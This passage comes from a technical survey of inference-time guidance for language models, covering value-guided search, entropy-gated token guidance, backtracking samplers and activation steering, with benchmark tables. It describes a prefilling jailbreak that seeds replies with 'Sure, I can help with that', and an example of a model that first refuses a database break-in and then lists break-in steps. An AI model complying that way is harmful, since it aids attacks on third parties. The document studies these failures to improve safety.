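|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Across all four benchmarks, ordinary PRM search did worse than Best-of-N in nine of 16 comparisons, although it used scores throughout the solution. Maximin search was at least as good as Best-of-N in all 16 and added less than 1% to the running time at the default settings.

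Across Joo and Klabjan's 16 comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of about 2 percentage points over ordinary PRM search. The largest gain, from 8.9% to 16.7% on the 2024 AIME, amounts to seven more correct answers in 90 attempts. The paper reports average gains of 17% to 35%, but these percentages are relative to the original accuracy, which was sometimes very low, so they can easily overstate the improvement.

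Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the accuracy of ordinary search by 12.7% and that of maximin search by 1.4%, in relative terms. This noise was independent for each score, whereas a PRM's errors on unfamiliar text are likely to be systematic. The benchmark results are more relevant to those errors, but they don't show whether maximin search's advantage grows with solution length.

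### A value model for long reasoning

The best results for value guidance on long text come from *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). Wang, Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces, totaling more than 30 billion tokens.

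Wang and colleagues trained their value model on unusually varied data. Models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote a total of 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 mathematics problems. The researchers cut each solution at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write a new ending from each. A program checked whether the final answer was correct, and the value model learned to predict from every token of the ending whether the solution would turn out correct, wrong or unfinished. As in Zhou and colleagues' method, one fixed model wrote all the endings, while the beginnings came from a wider range of text. The value model did not need to be retrained on guided text.

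The value model can score any token, but the search used it only at the end of each 4,096-token block. The search generated two continuations of each partial solution and kept the one the value model scored higher. It then chose the final answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their values. Guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, so a typical solution had about three scored blocks.

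The tests covered four high-school competitions with 30 problems each: the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME and of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. With the smallest DeepSeek model and a budget of 256 solutions per problem, average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no guidance | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Search with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM | 40.2% |
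| Search with the 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd PRM | 41.6% |
| Search with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data | 42.3% |
| Weighted vote with the value model, no search | 43.2% |
| Value-Guided Search | 45.7% |
| *At least one of 256 unguided solutions correct* | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from generating many solutions and voting. Weighting the votes with the value model adds 3.5 points, and using the model during generation adds another 2.5, equivalent to three of the 120 problems. Another test suggests that guidance has a real effect, since accuracy was lower across the tested budgets when Wang and colleagues selected blocks at random but kept the weighted vote.

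The two existing PRMs were much larger than the value model but barely improved on a majority vote. Wang and colleagues think the long DeepSeek traces were too different from the PRMs' training text. This fits the idea that suitable training data matter more than the scorer's size.

Guided solutions were also about 12% shorter. Up to half of the unguided solutions reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, often without an answer. The value model had learned to give these solutions low scores, so part of its benefit may come from avoiding unfinished solutions rather than recognising better reasoning. It still missed some serious errors. In one example, it gave a 34% chance of success to a block with a critical algebra mistake in otherwise coherent reasoning.

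### Larger budgets and stronger models

Wang and colleagues' Value-Guided Search stayed ahead of majority voting as the budget grew, whereas Yu and colleagues' searches fell behind independent sampling. The studies used different measures, and a weighted vote can improve even when coverage falls. But the design of Value-Guided Search also limits over-optimisation. Two continuations per partial solution worked best at every budget, and the larger of two random errors averages only about 0.6 standard deviations above zero. At larger budgets, splitting the search into several independent ones helped further.

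The advantage of guided search also depended on the vote. When Wang and colleagues instead took the finished solution with the highest value, guided search did no better than the same selection among unguided solutions. The value model was therefore useful for rejecting the weaker of two blocks, but less reliable for finding the best solution among many.

Wang and colleagues then used the same value model to guide larger models:

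| Guided model | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Value-Guided Search | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

The gain almost disappears for the largest model, whose accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 67.0% to 59.6% with guidance. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model's reasoning differs too much from the traces the scorer was trained on. The smaller budget and the model's stronger baseline may also have reduced the gain.

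The scorer's training data included beginnings written by models of up to 32 billion parameters, so unfamiliar text may not be the main difficulty. But the smallest model wrote all the endings, which means the scores strictly apply only to that model. A promising approach could get a low score because the small model would fail to complete it, and training on more varied beginnings wouldn't fix this.

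Wang and colleagues recommend training new value models on endings written by models about as capable as the one being guided. In mathematics, this mainly takes computation, because a program can check the answers. For open-ended tasks, a learned reward model would have to label the endings.

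## Should guidance act on every token or only on some?

Wang and colleagues' value model scored only about three blocks in a typical solution of 11,000 tokens, whereas guidance on every token would have made 11,000 adjustments. Each adjustment can improve the response, but it also takes computation and adds some of the scorer's error. Several recent methods therefore guide only selected tokens or longer stretches of text, and on short answers they often do as well as guidance on every token.

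### When a guided token is worth its cost

Guiding a token pays off only if the candidates' true values differ by more than the scorer's errors. When guidance is weak, its effect on the KL-penalised objective is roughly

net gain from guiding one token ≈ (variance of true values − variance of errors) / (2β)

Both variances are taken across the candidate tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values. Differences in true value let guidance raise the expected reward. Random errors don't raise it on average, but they still move the text away from the base model, which the objective penalises. If the errors vary more than the true values, it is better not to guide that token.

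This condition is harder to meet in longer responses, because a single token typically changes the expected reward less, and there is no reason to expect the scorer's errors to shrink at the same rate. But if a few tokens largely determine the outcome, guidance can act on only those.

Strong guidance can also cause errors on tokens that the base model would have got right. Suppose the base model gives the correct next token a probability of 99% and a wrong one 1%, and the scorer scores the wrong one 5 points too high. If guidance multiplies each probability by the exponential of the score, the wrong token's probability rises to 60%. Guidance can help much more where the base model is uncertain. If the base model is evenly split between two tokens and the scorer correctly scores the better one 5 points higher, the same rule raises that token's probability from 50% to 99%.

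### A gate at every position

The sparse method of Hu and colleagues adds a gate that switches guidance on or off before each token:

- gate open: next-token probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × value)
- gate closed: next-token probability = base probability

In this notation, a larger β means stronger guidance. When the gate is open, a value model scores the base model's ten most likely tokens. Hu and colleagues estimate that if the value model is as large as the base model, guiding every token adds about ten times the computation of ordinary generation, while guiding 20% of tokens adds about two times.

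They compared four kinds of gate on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, using the same prompts and the same separate reward model as in their comparison of value models. The entropy in the table measures the base model's uncertainty. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

| Where the gate opens | Result |
|---|---|
| At random positions | Worse than the entropy gate in every setting |
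| At the first tokens, up to a fixed number | Competitive on harmful requests when few tokens were guided, but soon levelled off and did worse on general instructions |
| Where attention reaches far back in the text | Less consistent gains |
| Where entropy is high | Highest scores, and steady gains over nearly the whole range of coverage |

The attention gate was based on the idea that a model attends to more distant tokens when it starts a new thought. Hu and colleagues also tried gates that respond to a sudden rise in entropy or attention distance, but a simple entropy threshold worked best. The best threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.0 is slightly lower than that of an even choice between three tokens.

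They then ran the entropy gate on the full benchmarks: 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, 805 instructions from AlpacaEval and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models were Qwen3 and Llama 3 versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Nearly all of them scored best with between 20% and 80% of tokens guided. In most settings, guiding about 20% of tokens matched choosing the best of eight complete responses. When a smaller value model guided a larger base model, the best percentage of tokens to guide was often even lower.

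With 20% to 40% of tokens guided, Qwen3 base models matched or beat the officially trained versions on most benchmarks. Llama base models still trailed theirs on helpfulness and honesty. Without guidance, the Llama models often repeated themselves or copied the prompt, and guidance did not fully fix this.

A direct comparison on 100 prompts per task suggests a smaller benefit from the gate. The first three columns of scores come from the reward model, and the last two from GPT-4o on a scale of 1 to 10.

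| Base model and task | No guidance | Every token | Selected tokens | GPT-4o: every token | GPT-4o: selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
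| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Guiding every token was slightly better in five of six comparisons on harmful requests, while guiding only selected tokens was better in five of six on general instructions. The gate saves computation on both tasks, but the evidence that it also improves quality comes mainly from general instructions with Qwen. The finding that 20% to 80% coverage works best is also biased toward partial coverage, because trying several partial settings and only one full setting gave partial coverage more chances at a high score.

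Results with stronger guidance are better evidence that guiding every token can do harm. When Hu and colleagues guided every token, raising the guidance strength β did not reliably improve the responses, and it clearly lowered both Qwen models' scores on general instructions. When they guided fewer tokens, higher strengths gave better results. They attribute the difference to noise in the value model and to conflict between its scores and the base model's probabilities.

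Their entropy measurements fit this explanation. Moderate guidance made the model more certain of its next token, but uncertainty rose again once guidance covered too many tokens or was too strong. This would happen if errors in the scores overrode tokens that the base model had been sure about.

The entropy gate can still select the wrong tokens to guide. A model may be uncertain only because two synonyms fit equally well, and it may be confident about a token that causes trouble later. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough sign of importance, and that the method depends on a value model that can inherit the reward model's biases. They tested responses of at most 256 tokens, so the best share of tokens to guide in long outputs is unknown.

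### Guiding blocks and segments

Block-level guidance, as in Controlled Decoding, covers the whole response with fewer decisions. The base model generates every candidate block, so each block is text it could have produced without guidance.

Choosing among blocks also limits the damage from a bad score. Picking the best of eight blocks can make any given block at most eight times as likely as it was under the base model, however wrong the scorer is. In the earlier example, a single scoring error made a wrong token 60 times as likely. The limit applies to each choice separately, so a scorer that makes the same mistake in every block can still move a long response far from the base model.

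Cascade Reward Sampling, the method of Li and colleagues, ends its segments where the base model becomes uncertain, so it makes its decisions at the same kind of position where Hu and colleagues' gate opens. A segment also ends if it reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens. The base model writes one segment, a reward model scores the whole response so far, and the method accepts the segment with probability

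exp((reward − threshold) / β), or 1 if the reward is above the threshold

After a rejection, the base model writes a new segment from the same point. Easy segments pass on the first attempt, so most of the extra computation goes to difficult ones. Li and colleagues report that this approach cut decoding time by about 70% compared with existing methods.

The threshold rises steadily with the length of the text, because longer partial responses tend to score higher. It starts between the score of the prompt alone and the target for the finished response, which makes the test stricter for early segments. Li and colleagues chose this starting point because they consider the opening more important for the overall result. But the method never goes back to an accepted segment, so a weak one that gets through continues to lower the score of everything after it, and the rising threshold could cause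 many rejections later in a long response.

All methods that choose among the base model's own blocks also depend on the model generating a good one. If only one continuation in 1,000 is acceptable, eight attempts will include an acceptable one less than 1% of the time.

### Nudging a few tokens with gradients

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tries to find tokens that the base model would seldom propose. Its method, GGRO, works on one segment at a time:

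1. The base model writes a segment until its entropy passes a threshold.
2. The reward model scores the segment. Its gradient estimates how the score would change if a different token stood at the start.
3. GGRO puts the most promising token there, and the base model writes the rest of the segment again.
4. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

The safety test used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Each harmful request came with a reply that already began "Sure, I can help with that." The table shows how often a safety classifier judged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to these requests unsafe, how often the model refused harmless requests, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

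| Method | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS, every token | 43.1% | 4.0% | 51.4% |
| Search over 30-token blocks | 34.9% | 1.6% | 51.2% |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 35.6% | 4.4% | 50.3% |
| Best of 64 complete responses | 34.3% | 0.4% | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 54.0% |

GGRO nudged about 10% of the tokens in its responses to the harmful requests. When a higher entropy threshold reduced that share to 6%, unsafe answers rose from 26% to 38%. Raising the share to 16% brought almost no further improvement. These figures come from 100 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

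The gradient mattered mainly for safety. Without it, GGRO only chooses the best of several segments written by the base model, and unsafe answers rose from 26% to 38%. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%, so nearly all the improvement there came from choosing among segments. This fits the gradient's purpose, since the base model may rarely propose a refusal after a compliant opening but often proposes reasonable steps in an argument. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GGRO was only slightly safer than Cascade Reward Sampling, with 59.4% of answers unsafe compared with 60.5%.

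### How much a few tokens can change

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a few good corrections can help. Qwen3-0.6B-Base wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a stronger model, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, occasionally supplied a single token. It did so where its next-token probabilities differed most from the small model's, without using a scorer.

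Most tokens contributed almost nothing to the disagreement, and the strongest disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through a solution. Words that set out a plan or change direction, such as "first", "but" and "wait", made up about 2% of the tokens that could be classed as either planning or calculation, but their share was 33% among the tokens that the larger model supplied.

The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

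| Tokens supplied by the larger model | Accuracy | Problems with at least one correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| 25%, at random | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| 25%, all at the start | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| 4%, where the models disagreed most | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| 13%, where the models disagreed most | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| 8%, where the small model was uncertain | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| *Small model after reasoning training, no help* | 43.4% | 64.1% |
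| *Larger model alone* | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing 4% of all tokens closed 91% of the gap between the small model and its reasoning-trained version when a problem counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. In average accuracy, it closed only 53% of that gap and about a quarter of the gap to the larger model. Results also varied by model family. With a Llama pair, replacing 3% of tokens closed only 21% of the gap to the stronger model in the number of problems with at least one correct attempt, and closing 91% required replacing 20% of tokens.

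Replacing the 4% of tokens on which the models disagreed most worked better than replacing 25% of tokens chosen at random or taken from the start. The small model's entropy was an even better signal for where to replace tokens, which supports Hu and colleagues' choice of gate in a setting where solutions could run to 16,384 tokens.

A scorer might not achieve the same improvement. The larger model can solve most of these problems itself and supplies tokens that suit its own way of solving them. A value model only ranks the small model's candidates, and it may rank them wrongly. Shen and colleagues' results therefore support guiding a few well-chosen positions in long reasoning, provided the guidance is good.

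### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of a response, according to a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues that Hu and colleagues draw on. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding that, for alignment training in general, the differences between an aligned and an unaligned model's token probabilities shrink as the response continues.

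This makes refusals unusually easy to guide. Once a reply begins with "I can't help with that", the base model will probably keep refusing, because that is how refusals continue in its training text.

Hu and colleagues' results fit this account. Guiding only the start of a reply was competitive with the entropy gate on harmful requests when both guided few tokens, but not on general instructions. The gate turned guidance on mostly near the start of replies to harmful requests, but throughout replies to general instructions. It also turned guidance on more often for harmful requests, because the base models' predictions were less certain there.

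Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, took the idea of a brief early intervention further with activation steering. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds a vector to the model's activations only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes the next few tokens, whereas ordinary steering keeps adding it throughout the response. For safety steering, the vector is the difference between the model's average activations on 100 harmless and 100 harmful examples.

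They steered four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters toward safety, positive sentiment, politeness and two answer formats, and measured how much accuracy the models lost on MMLU-Pro or on mathematics problems. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the model's accuracy. Full steering sometimes gave stronger control but usually reduced accuracy more. Steering OLMo 3 7B beyond a short prefix made it only slightly safer and reduced its accuracy further.

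The size of this advantage is uncertain because the tests of additive steering used only four strengths, each ten times the previous one. A strength between two of these values might have given full steering a better balance between control and accuracy. Zhu and Zhu also compared short prefixes with steering that weakened gradually or adapted to the text. Some of these alternatives gave stronger control, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

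Steering at the start of an output can affect text much later. In the tests of answer format, the model had to end its solution with a particular sentence after reasoning that could run to 4,096 tokens, and early steering still influenced that final line.

Token-level guidance may not last as well as activation steering, because once it stops, it influences later output only through the words it chose. Activation steering also changes the model's internal representation of the steered token, which the model continues to use as it writes. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate the effect of this changed representation from that of the generated text. A guided opening such as "I can't help" leaves a refusal in the text for the model to continue from, but an opening such as "To solve this" doesn't indicate how the last line should be formatted.

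### When a safe opening is not enough

A prefilling attack defeats guidance that acts only on the opening, because the attacker has already written the opening. GGRO cut unsafe answers roughly in half under this attack by acting later in the response. This is direct evidence that later tokens can matter for safety, at least when the opening is bad.

A model can also start well and go wrong without an attacker's help. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help breaking into a company's database and leaking confidential information. The unguided Qwen3-1.7B replies that this is a serious crime and should not be done. It then writes "However", says the user might have permission, and lists steps for the break-in. A scorer applied only to the first sentence would have missed those steps.

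An entropy gate runs throughout the response and might catch the turn at "However". But once the model has started a list of harmful instructions, the next words can become quite predictable, and the gate may stay closed. A check at regular intervals, such as at the end of each block, would still score this text, but the system would then need a way to remove the bad passage or steer the response out of it.

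Safety tests of long answers would need cases where harmful content appears only after hundreds or thousands of acceptable tokens. The safety tests of GGRO and of Hu and colleagues stopped at 256 tokens, and those of Zhu and Zhu stopped at 512. All three tested single replies, not conversations in which the danger builds over many turns.

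## Can going back and regenerating keep errors from building up?

Guidance that only adds tokens can't remove a bad passage. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), can also delete tokens. If the scorer gives complete responses their true reward, VGB's finished responses follow the target distribution even when the value estimates for partial responses are wrong. This takes many extra steps.

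### A walk on the tree of prefixes

All possible prefixes form a tree. The empty text is the root, each prefix has one child for every possible next token, and the complete responses are the leaves. Ordinary guidance goes from the root to a leaf without turning back, while VGB moves at random in both directions. At each step it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring prefix, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

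- adding a token: base(token | prefix) × V̂(prefix + token)
- deleting the last token: V̂(prefix)

The weights for adding tokens are the same as in ordinary guidance. The pauses keep the walk from alternating forever between odd and even lengths.

In the three-letter task with two-letter responses, "a" and "b" each have a true value of 2/3. Suppose the scorer is right about "b" but gives "a" twice its true value, and that complete responses get their true reward. The letter "c" has zero weight and never appears.

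| Current text | Stay | Delete the last letter | Add "a" | Add "b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/2 | | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| "a" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| "b" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Any complete response | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |

VGB might add "a", pause for a step, delete the "a", and then add "b" and "a" to complete "ba". The walk continues for a fixed number of steps, and the final text counts only if it is complete.

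Ordinary guidance would start two thirds of its responses with "a", compared with half in the target. From the empty text, VGB also moves to "a" twice as often as to "b". But the overestimate also makes VGB more likely to delete "a". When VGB leaves "a", it deletes the letter two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for "b". In the long run, VGB spends 5% of its steps on each of "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", so the four responses are equally likely, as in the target.

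### Why the finished responses come out right

The same cancellation works on any tree. Give the link between each prefix and its parent the number base(prefix) × V̂(prefix), where base(prefix) is the base model's probability of writing the whole prefix. VGB chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to these numbers. In the long run, a walk of this kind spends time at each position in proportion to the sum of the numbers on its links. A complete response has only one link, so

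time spent at a complete response ∝ base(response) × V̂(response)

If V̂(response) is the true exp(reward/β), this is the target distribution. The estimates for unfinished text don't appear in the formula. They affect only how long the walk takes to settle and how much time it spends on unfinished text.

Backtracking does not cancel an error in the final score. If the scorer also doubled the value of the complete response "aa", it would make up 40% of finished responses instead of 25%. Developers can usually meet the requirement for an accurate final score by scoring complete responses with the reward model itself, but backtracking doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

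### What the guarantees cost

With exact values, VGB is equally likely to add a token or delete one, because the value of a prefix equals the average value one token later. The length of the text therefore follows a random walk, which typically needs about H² steps to reach H tokens.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ steps are enough when every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. However, the walk may still be at an unfinished prefix after those steps. The chance of a complete response is at least 1 / (8(1 + ε)H), so getting one can take around H runs, or H³ steps in total. Pausing longer at complete responses reduces the total to H², which the researchers suspect may be the limit for algorithms like VGB.

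The table applies these rates to a 1,000-token response, assuming 100 steps per second. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the factors involving ε. The rates for VGB are upper limits, so a real run may finish sooner.

| Method | Growth | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | H | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| VGB with longer pauses at complete responses | H² | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
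| VGB with repeated runs | H³ | 1 billion | 116 days |
| VGB when only the average error is small | H⁵ | 1 quadrillion | about 317,000 years |

Ordinary training doesn't keep every estimate within a fixed factor, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse scorers whose error ratios are small on average over the target's text (last row). This analysis doesn't assume access to the true reward. They did not try to find the lowest possible power of H for this case.

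The guarantee is also weaker here. It limits how much rarer VGB can make typical target responses, but doesn't require VGB to match the target. For 1,000 tokens, ε = 0.1 and an allowance of 10% for exceptions, VGB can make them at most about 580,000 times rarer than in the target. This limit grows only in proportion to length, whereas ordinary guidance can make responses exponentially rarer. A developer who only wants a high reward can run VGB many times and keep the best result.

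Backtracking can fail even when the scorer's average error on the base model's own text is small. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where that error is nearly zero, but the scores contain no information about a response that makes up half of the target distribution. Backtracking therefore can't replace training the scorer on the kind of text that guidance produces.

In theory, working in blocks reduces computation. A 1,000-token response has only about 31 blocks of 32 tokens, and 31² is about 1,000. But VGB must find suitable blocks by sampling from the base model, and in unfavourable cases a single 32-token block could take billions of samples.

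### Experiments with up to 50 tokens

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each walk at the first complete response. This saves time but gives up the exact guarantee. In the two-letter example, 57% of responses would then start with "a", compared with 67% under ordinary guidance and 50% in the target.

One test used strings of 32 brackets, which had to open and close in the right order. The researchers trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then had it complete a string that began with 16 round ones. They drew 3,000 completions with each method, using a trained value model but not the true reward.

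| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Ordinary token-level guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for every 8-token block | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |

VGB was much more accurate than ordinary guidance, but took 23 times as many steps. Choosing the best candidate at every token was slightly more accurate than VGB, but produced far less variety. VGB's small lead in variety over ordinary guidance means little, because its roughly 1,000 additional correct completions gave it more chances to produce different ones.

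Rohatgi and colleagues then used the true reward on 12 unusual openings and measured how far the positions of the opening brackets differed from the target. The average error was 0.39 for ordinary guidance and 0.25 for VGB, which did better on all 12. Drawing completions from the base model until one is correct is much simpler and has no such error. It took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, so VGB saved only about a third of the work at this length. The saving should grow with length, because the simpler method can become exponentially slower.

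VGB also found rewarded strings in less actual running time than ordinary guidance on strings of 32 to 50 binary digits, where some mistakes became obvious only one digit later. This held once the value model had learned to recognise these mistakes, and the advantage grew with string length.

The gains were smaller when the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function in 32 tokens. VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for ordinary guidance. It matched the distribution of object types slightly less well, though the difference was within the margin of error. With either method, 37% of the test cases were distinct. VGB produced valid test cases more often when neither method had the true reward, but this advantage disappeared when the value model used only the internal state at the latest token instead of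 an average over all the generated tokens.

VGB can even work without a trained scorer. For the 32-token story without the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues scored every acceptable prefix as α to the power of the number of tokens left, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. VGB then deletes a token with a probability, apart from pauses, of

α / (α + share of next tokens without an "e")

where the share is weighted by the base model's probabilities. At α = 0.3, VGB goes back 25% of the time when 90% of the probability is on acceptable tokens, and 75% of the time when only 10% is. It therefore tends to back out of a word that it can hardly finish without an "e". GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting stories more coherent than those from ordinary guidance. The advantage was larger at 16 tokens than at 8, but about the same at 16 and 32.

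### Cheaper ways to go back

VGB wastes many steps by reversing direction, so Rohatgi and colleagues tried a version with momentum, which tends to keep adding or keep deleting. On the bracket task, it needed only 78 steps and got 96.4% of completions right. But on the 12 unusual openings, its distribution was about as far from the target as ordinary guidance's, so the faster version lost VGB's main benefit.

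Sequential Monte Carlo avoids the long wait by working on many responses in parallel. Golowich and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to VGB's under the same limit on errors. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the method needs on the order of 1,000 parallel copies. The total work is again about a million steps, but VGB has to take them one after another, while Sequential Monte Carlo can finish in about 1,000 rounds with enough hardware. On the vast majority of 500 math problems, it was at least as accurate with 32 copies as Best-of-N with 32 solutions.

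Golowich and colleagues show that when scores are imperfect, any method that chooses which partial responses to keep without using later scores needs more copies as responses get longer. The minimum number they prove is necessary grows very slowly with length.

Researchers have also extended VGB to other kinds of generators. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in missing positions in varying orders. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to continuous outputs such as images, where it kept improving results after a comparison method without backtracking had stopped improving. The compute used for scoring could still cancel the gains at small budgets, and errors in the scores could slow the walk.

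Backtracking can take much less computation when the goal is a single good answer instead of a sample from the target. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) proves that the fastest method never has to go back more than one step. The method generates a next step from the best partial solution so far, keeps the step if it brings the answer closer, and otherwise discards it and tries again. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, and each attempt at a step has an even chance of hitting a dead end. This method needs 200 step attempts on average, while writing complete solutions independently would succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries.

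On the Game of 24, a variant of the method solved 81% of the puzzles with 15,300 tokens per puzzle, compared with 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts, an established search method. The 81% counts the better of two runs.

The proof assumes that the method knows how many more steps each partial solution needs on average. Azarmehr and colleagues show that random errors in this number do limited harm if repeated estimates have independent errors, because the method can average them. If the errors are fixed and in the worst places, no efficient method exists. A learned scorer usually gives the same text the same score, so averaging repeated scores would not help.

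### When a verifier rejects good prefixes

Methods that discard text for good have a further weakness, because the scorer may reject a prefix that could still succeed. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, call the frequency of this error the false-prune rate. If the rate is at most a at each of M branch points along a sound path, then

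chance that the path survives ≥ (1 − a)^M

With 100 branch points, a rate of 1% gives the 37% seen earlier for guided search, and reaching 90% requires a rate of about 0.1%.

VGB is less vulnerable because it can return to a prefix it has left. Suppose the scorer in the two-letter example is right about "a" but gives "b" only a tenth of its true value. When VGB leaves the empty text, it chooses "b" only 9% of the time. But once at "b", it completes the response 91% of the time instead of 50%, which makes up for the rare visits. If the scorer gives "b" a score of zero, however, VGB never visits it. A verifier that only accepts or rejects can therefore cut off good responses even with backtracking.

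A search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidates can prune the best path even when every value is exact. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes 40 random binary digits. Starting with a 1 guarantees a reward of about two millionths, while starting with a 0 earns a reward of 1 if the last 20 digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Strings that start with a 1 have twice the average reward of strings that start with a 0, so the search discards every string that starts with a 0, even if it keeps half a million candidates. Sampling from the target instead gives an average reward of at least a third.

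A verifier can also make the opposite error and accept a bad step. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a soundness error, and calls rejecting a correct step a completeness error. A verifier that rejects every doubtful step makes few soundness errors but many completeness errors. For some types of verifier, allowing one more soundness error during training removes an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors.

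Balcan and colleagues argue that completeness errors often do less harm, because the system can ask the generator to try again. To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose a model proposes a correct next step half the time and tries again after every rejection.

| Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Attempts per step | Chance that all 100 steps are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
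| 1% | 10% | 2.2 | 33% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.9 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.2 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 4.0 | 82% |

Accepting fewer wrong steps helps far more than rejecting fewer correct ones. But the example assumes each new attempt has a fresh chance of acceptance. If only one continuation can succeed and the verifier always rejects it, regenerating doesn't help, and the false-prune formula applies.

Going back can also confuse the verifier. Whether a partial solution can still succeed depends on its current state, not on abandoned attempts. Phua and colleagues trained small transformers on records of a program solving logic puzzles with 50 variables. When two different search histories led to the same state, an ordinary transformer chose the same next action only 71% of the time. A version that could not read earlier search steps always chose the same action. Given only the puzzle and its current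 state, this version solved 93% of the puzzles, compared with 5% for the ordinary one.

VGB avoids this problem because its scorer reads only the current prefix. A reasoning model that leaves its failed attempts in the text still has it, and Phua and colleagues suggest that clearing those attempts from the context might help. Their verifier also had an easier task than a value model for language, because it only had to detect contradictions that the puzzle-solving program had already exposed. Their attempts to train it to predict dead ends earlier brought no benefit.

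## Does activation steering fade or break down over long answers and conversations?

The tests of token-level guidance described so far all end with a single response, but researchers have tested activation steering for longer, over conversations of up to 20 turns and reasoning of several thousand tokens. Their results are hard to compare because "drift" can mean different failures. The intended trait may weaken, or it may persist while the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The activations may also look right while the behaviour does not. These failures need different remedies, but a single score may not distinguish them.

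### Fixed and projection-based steering

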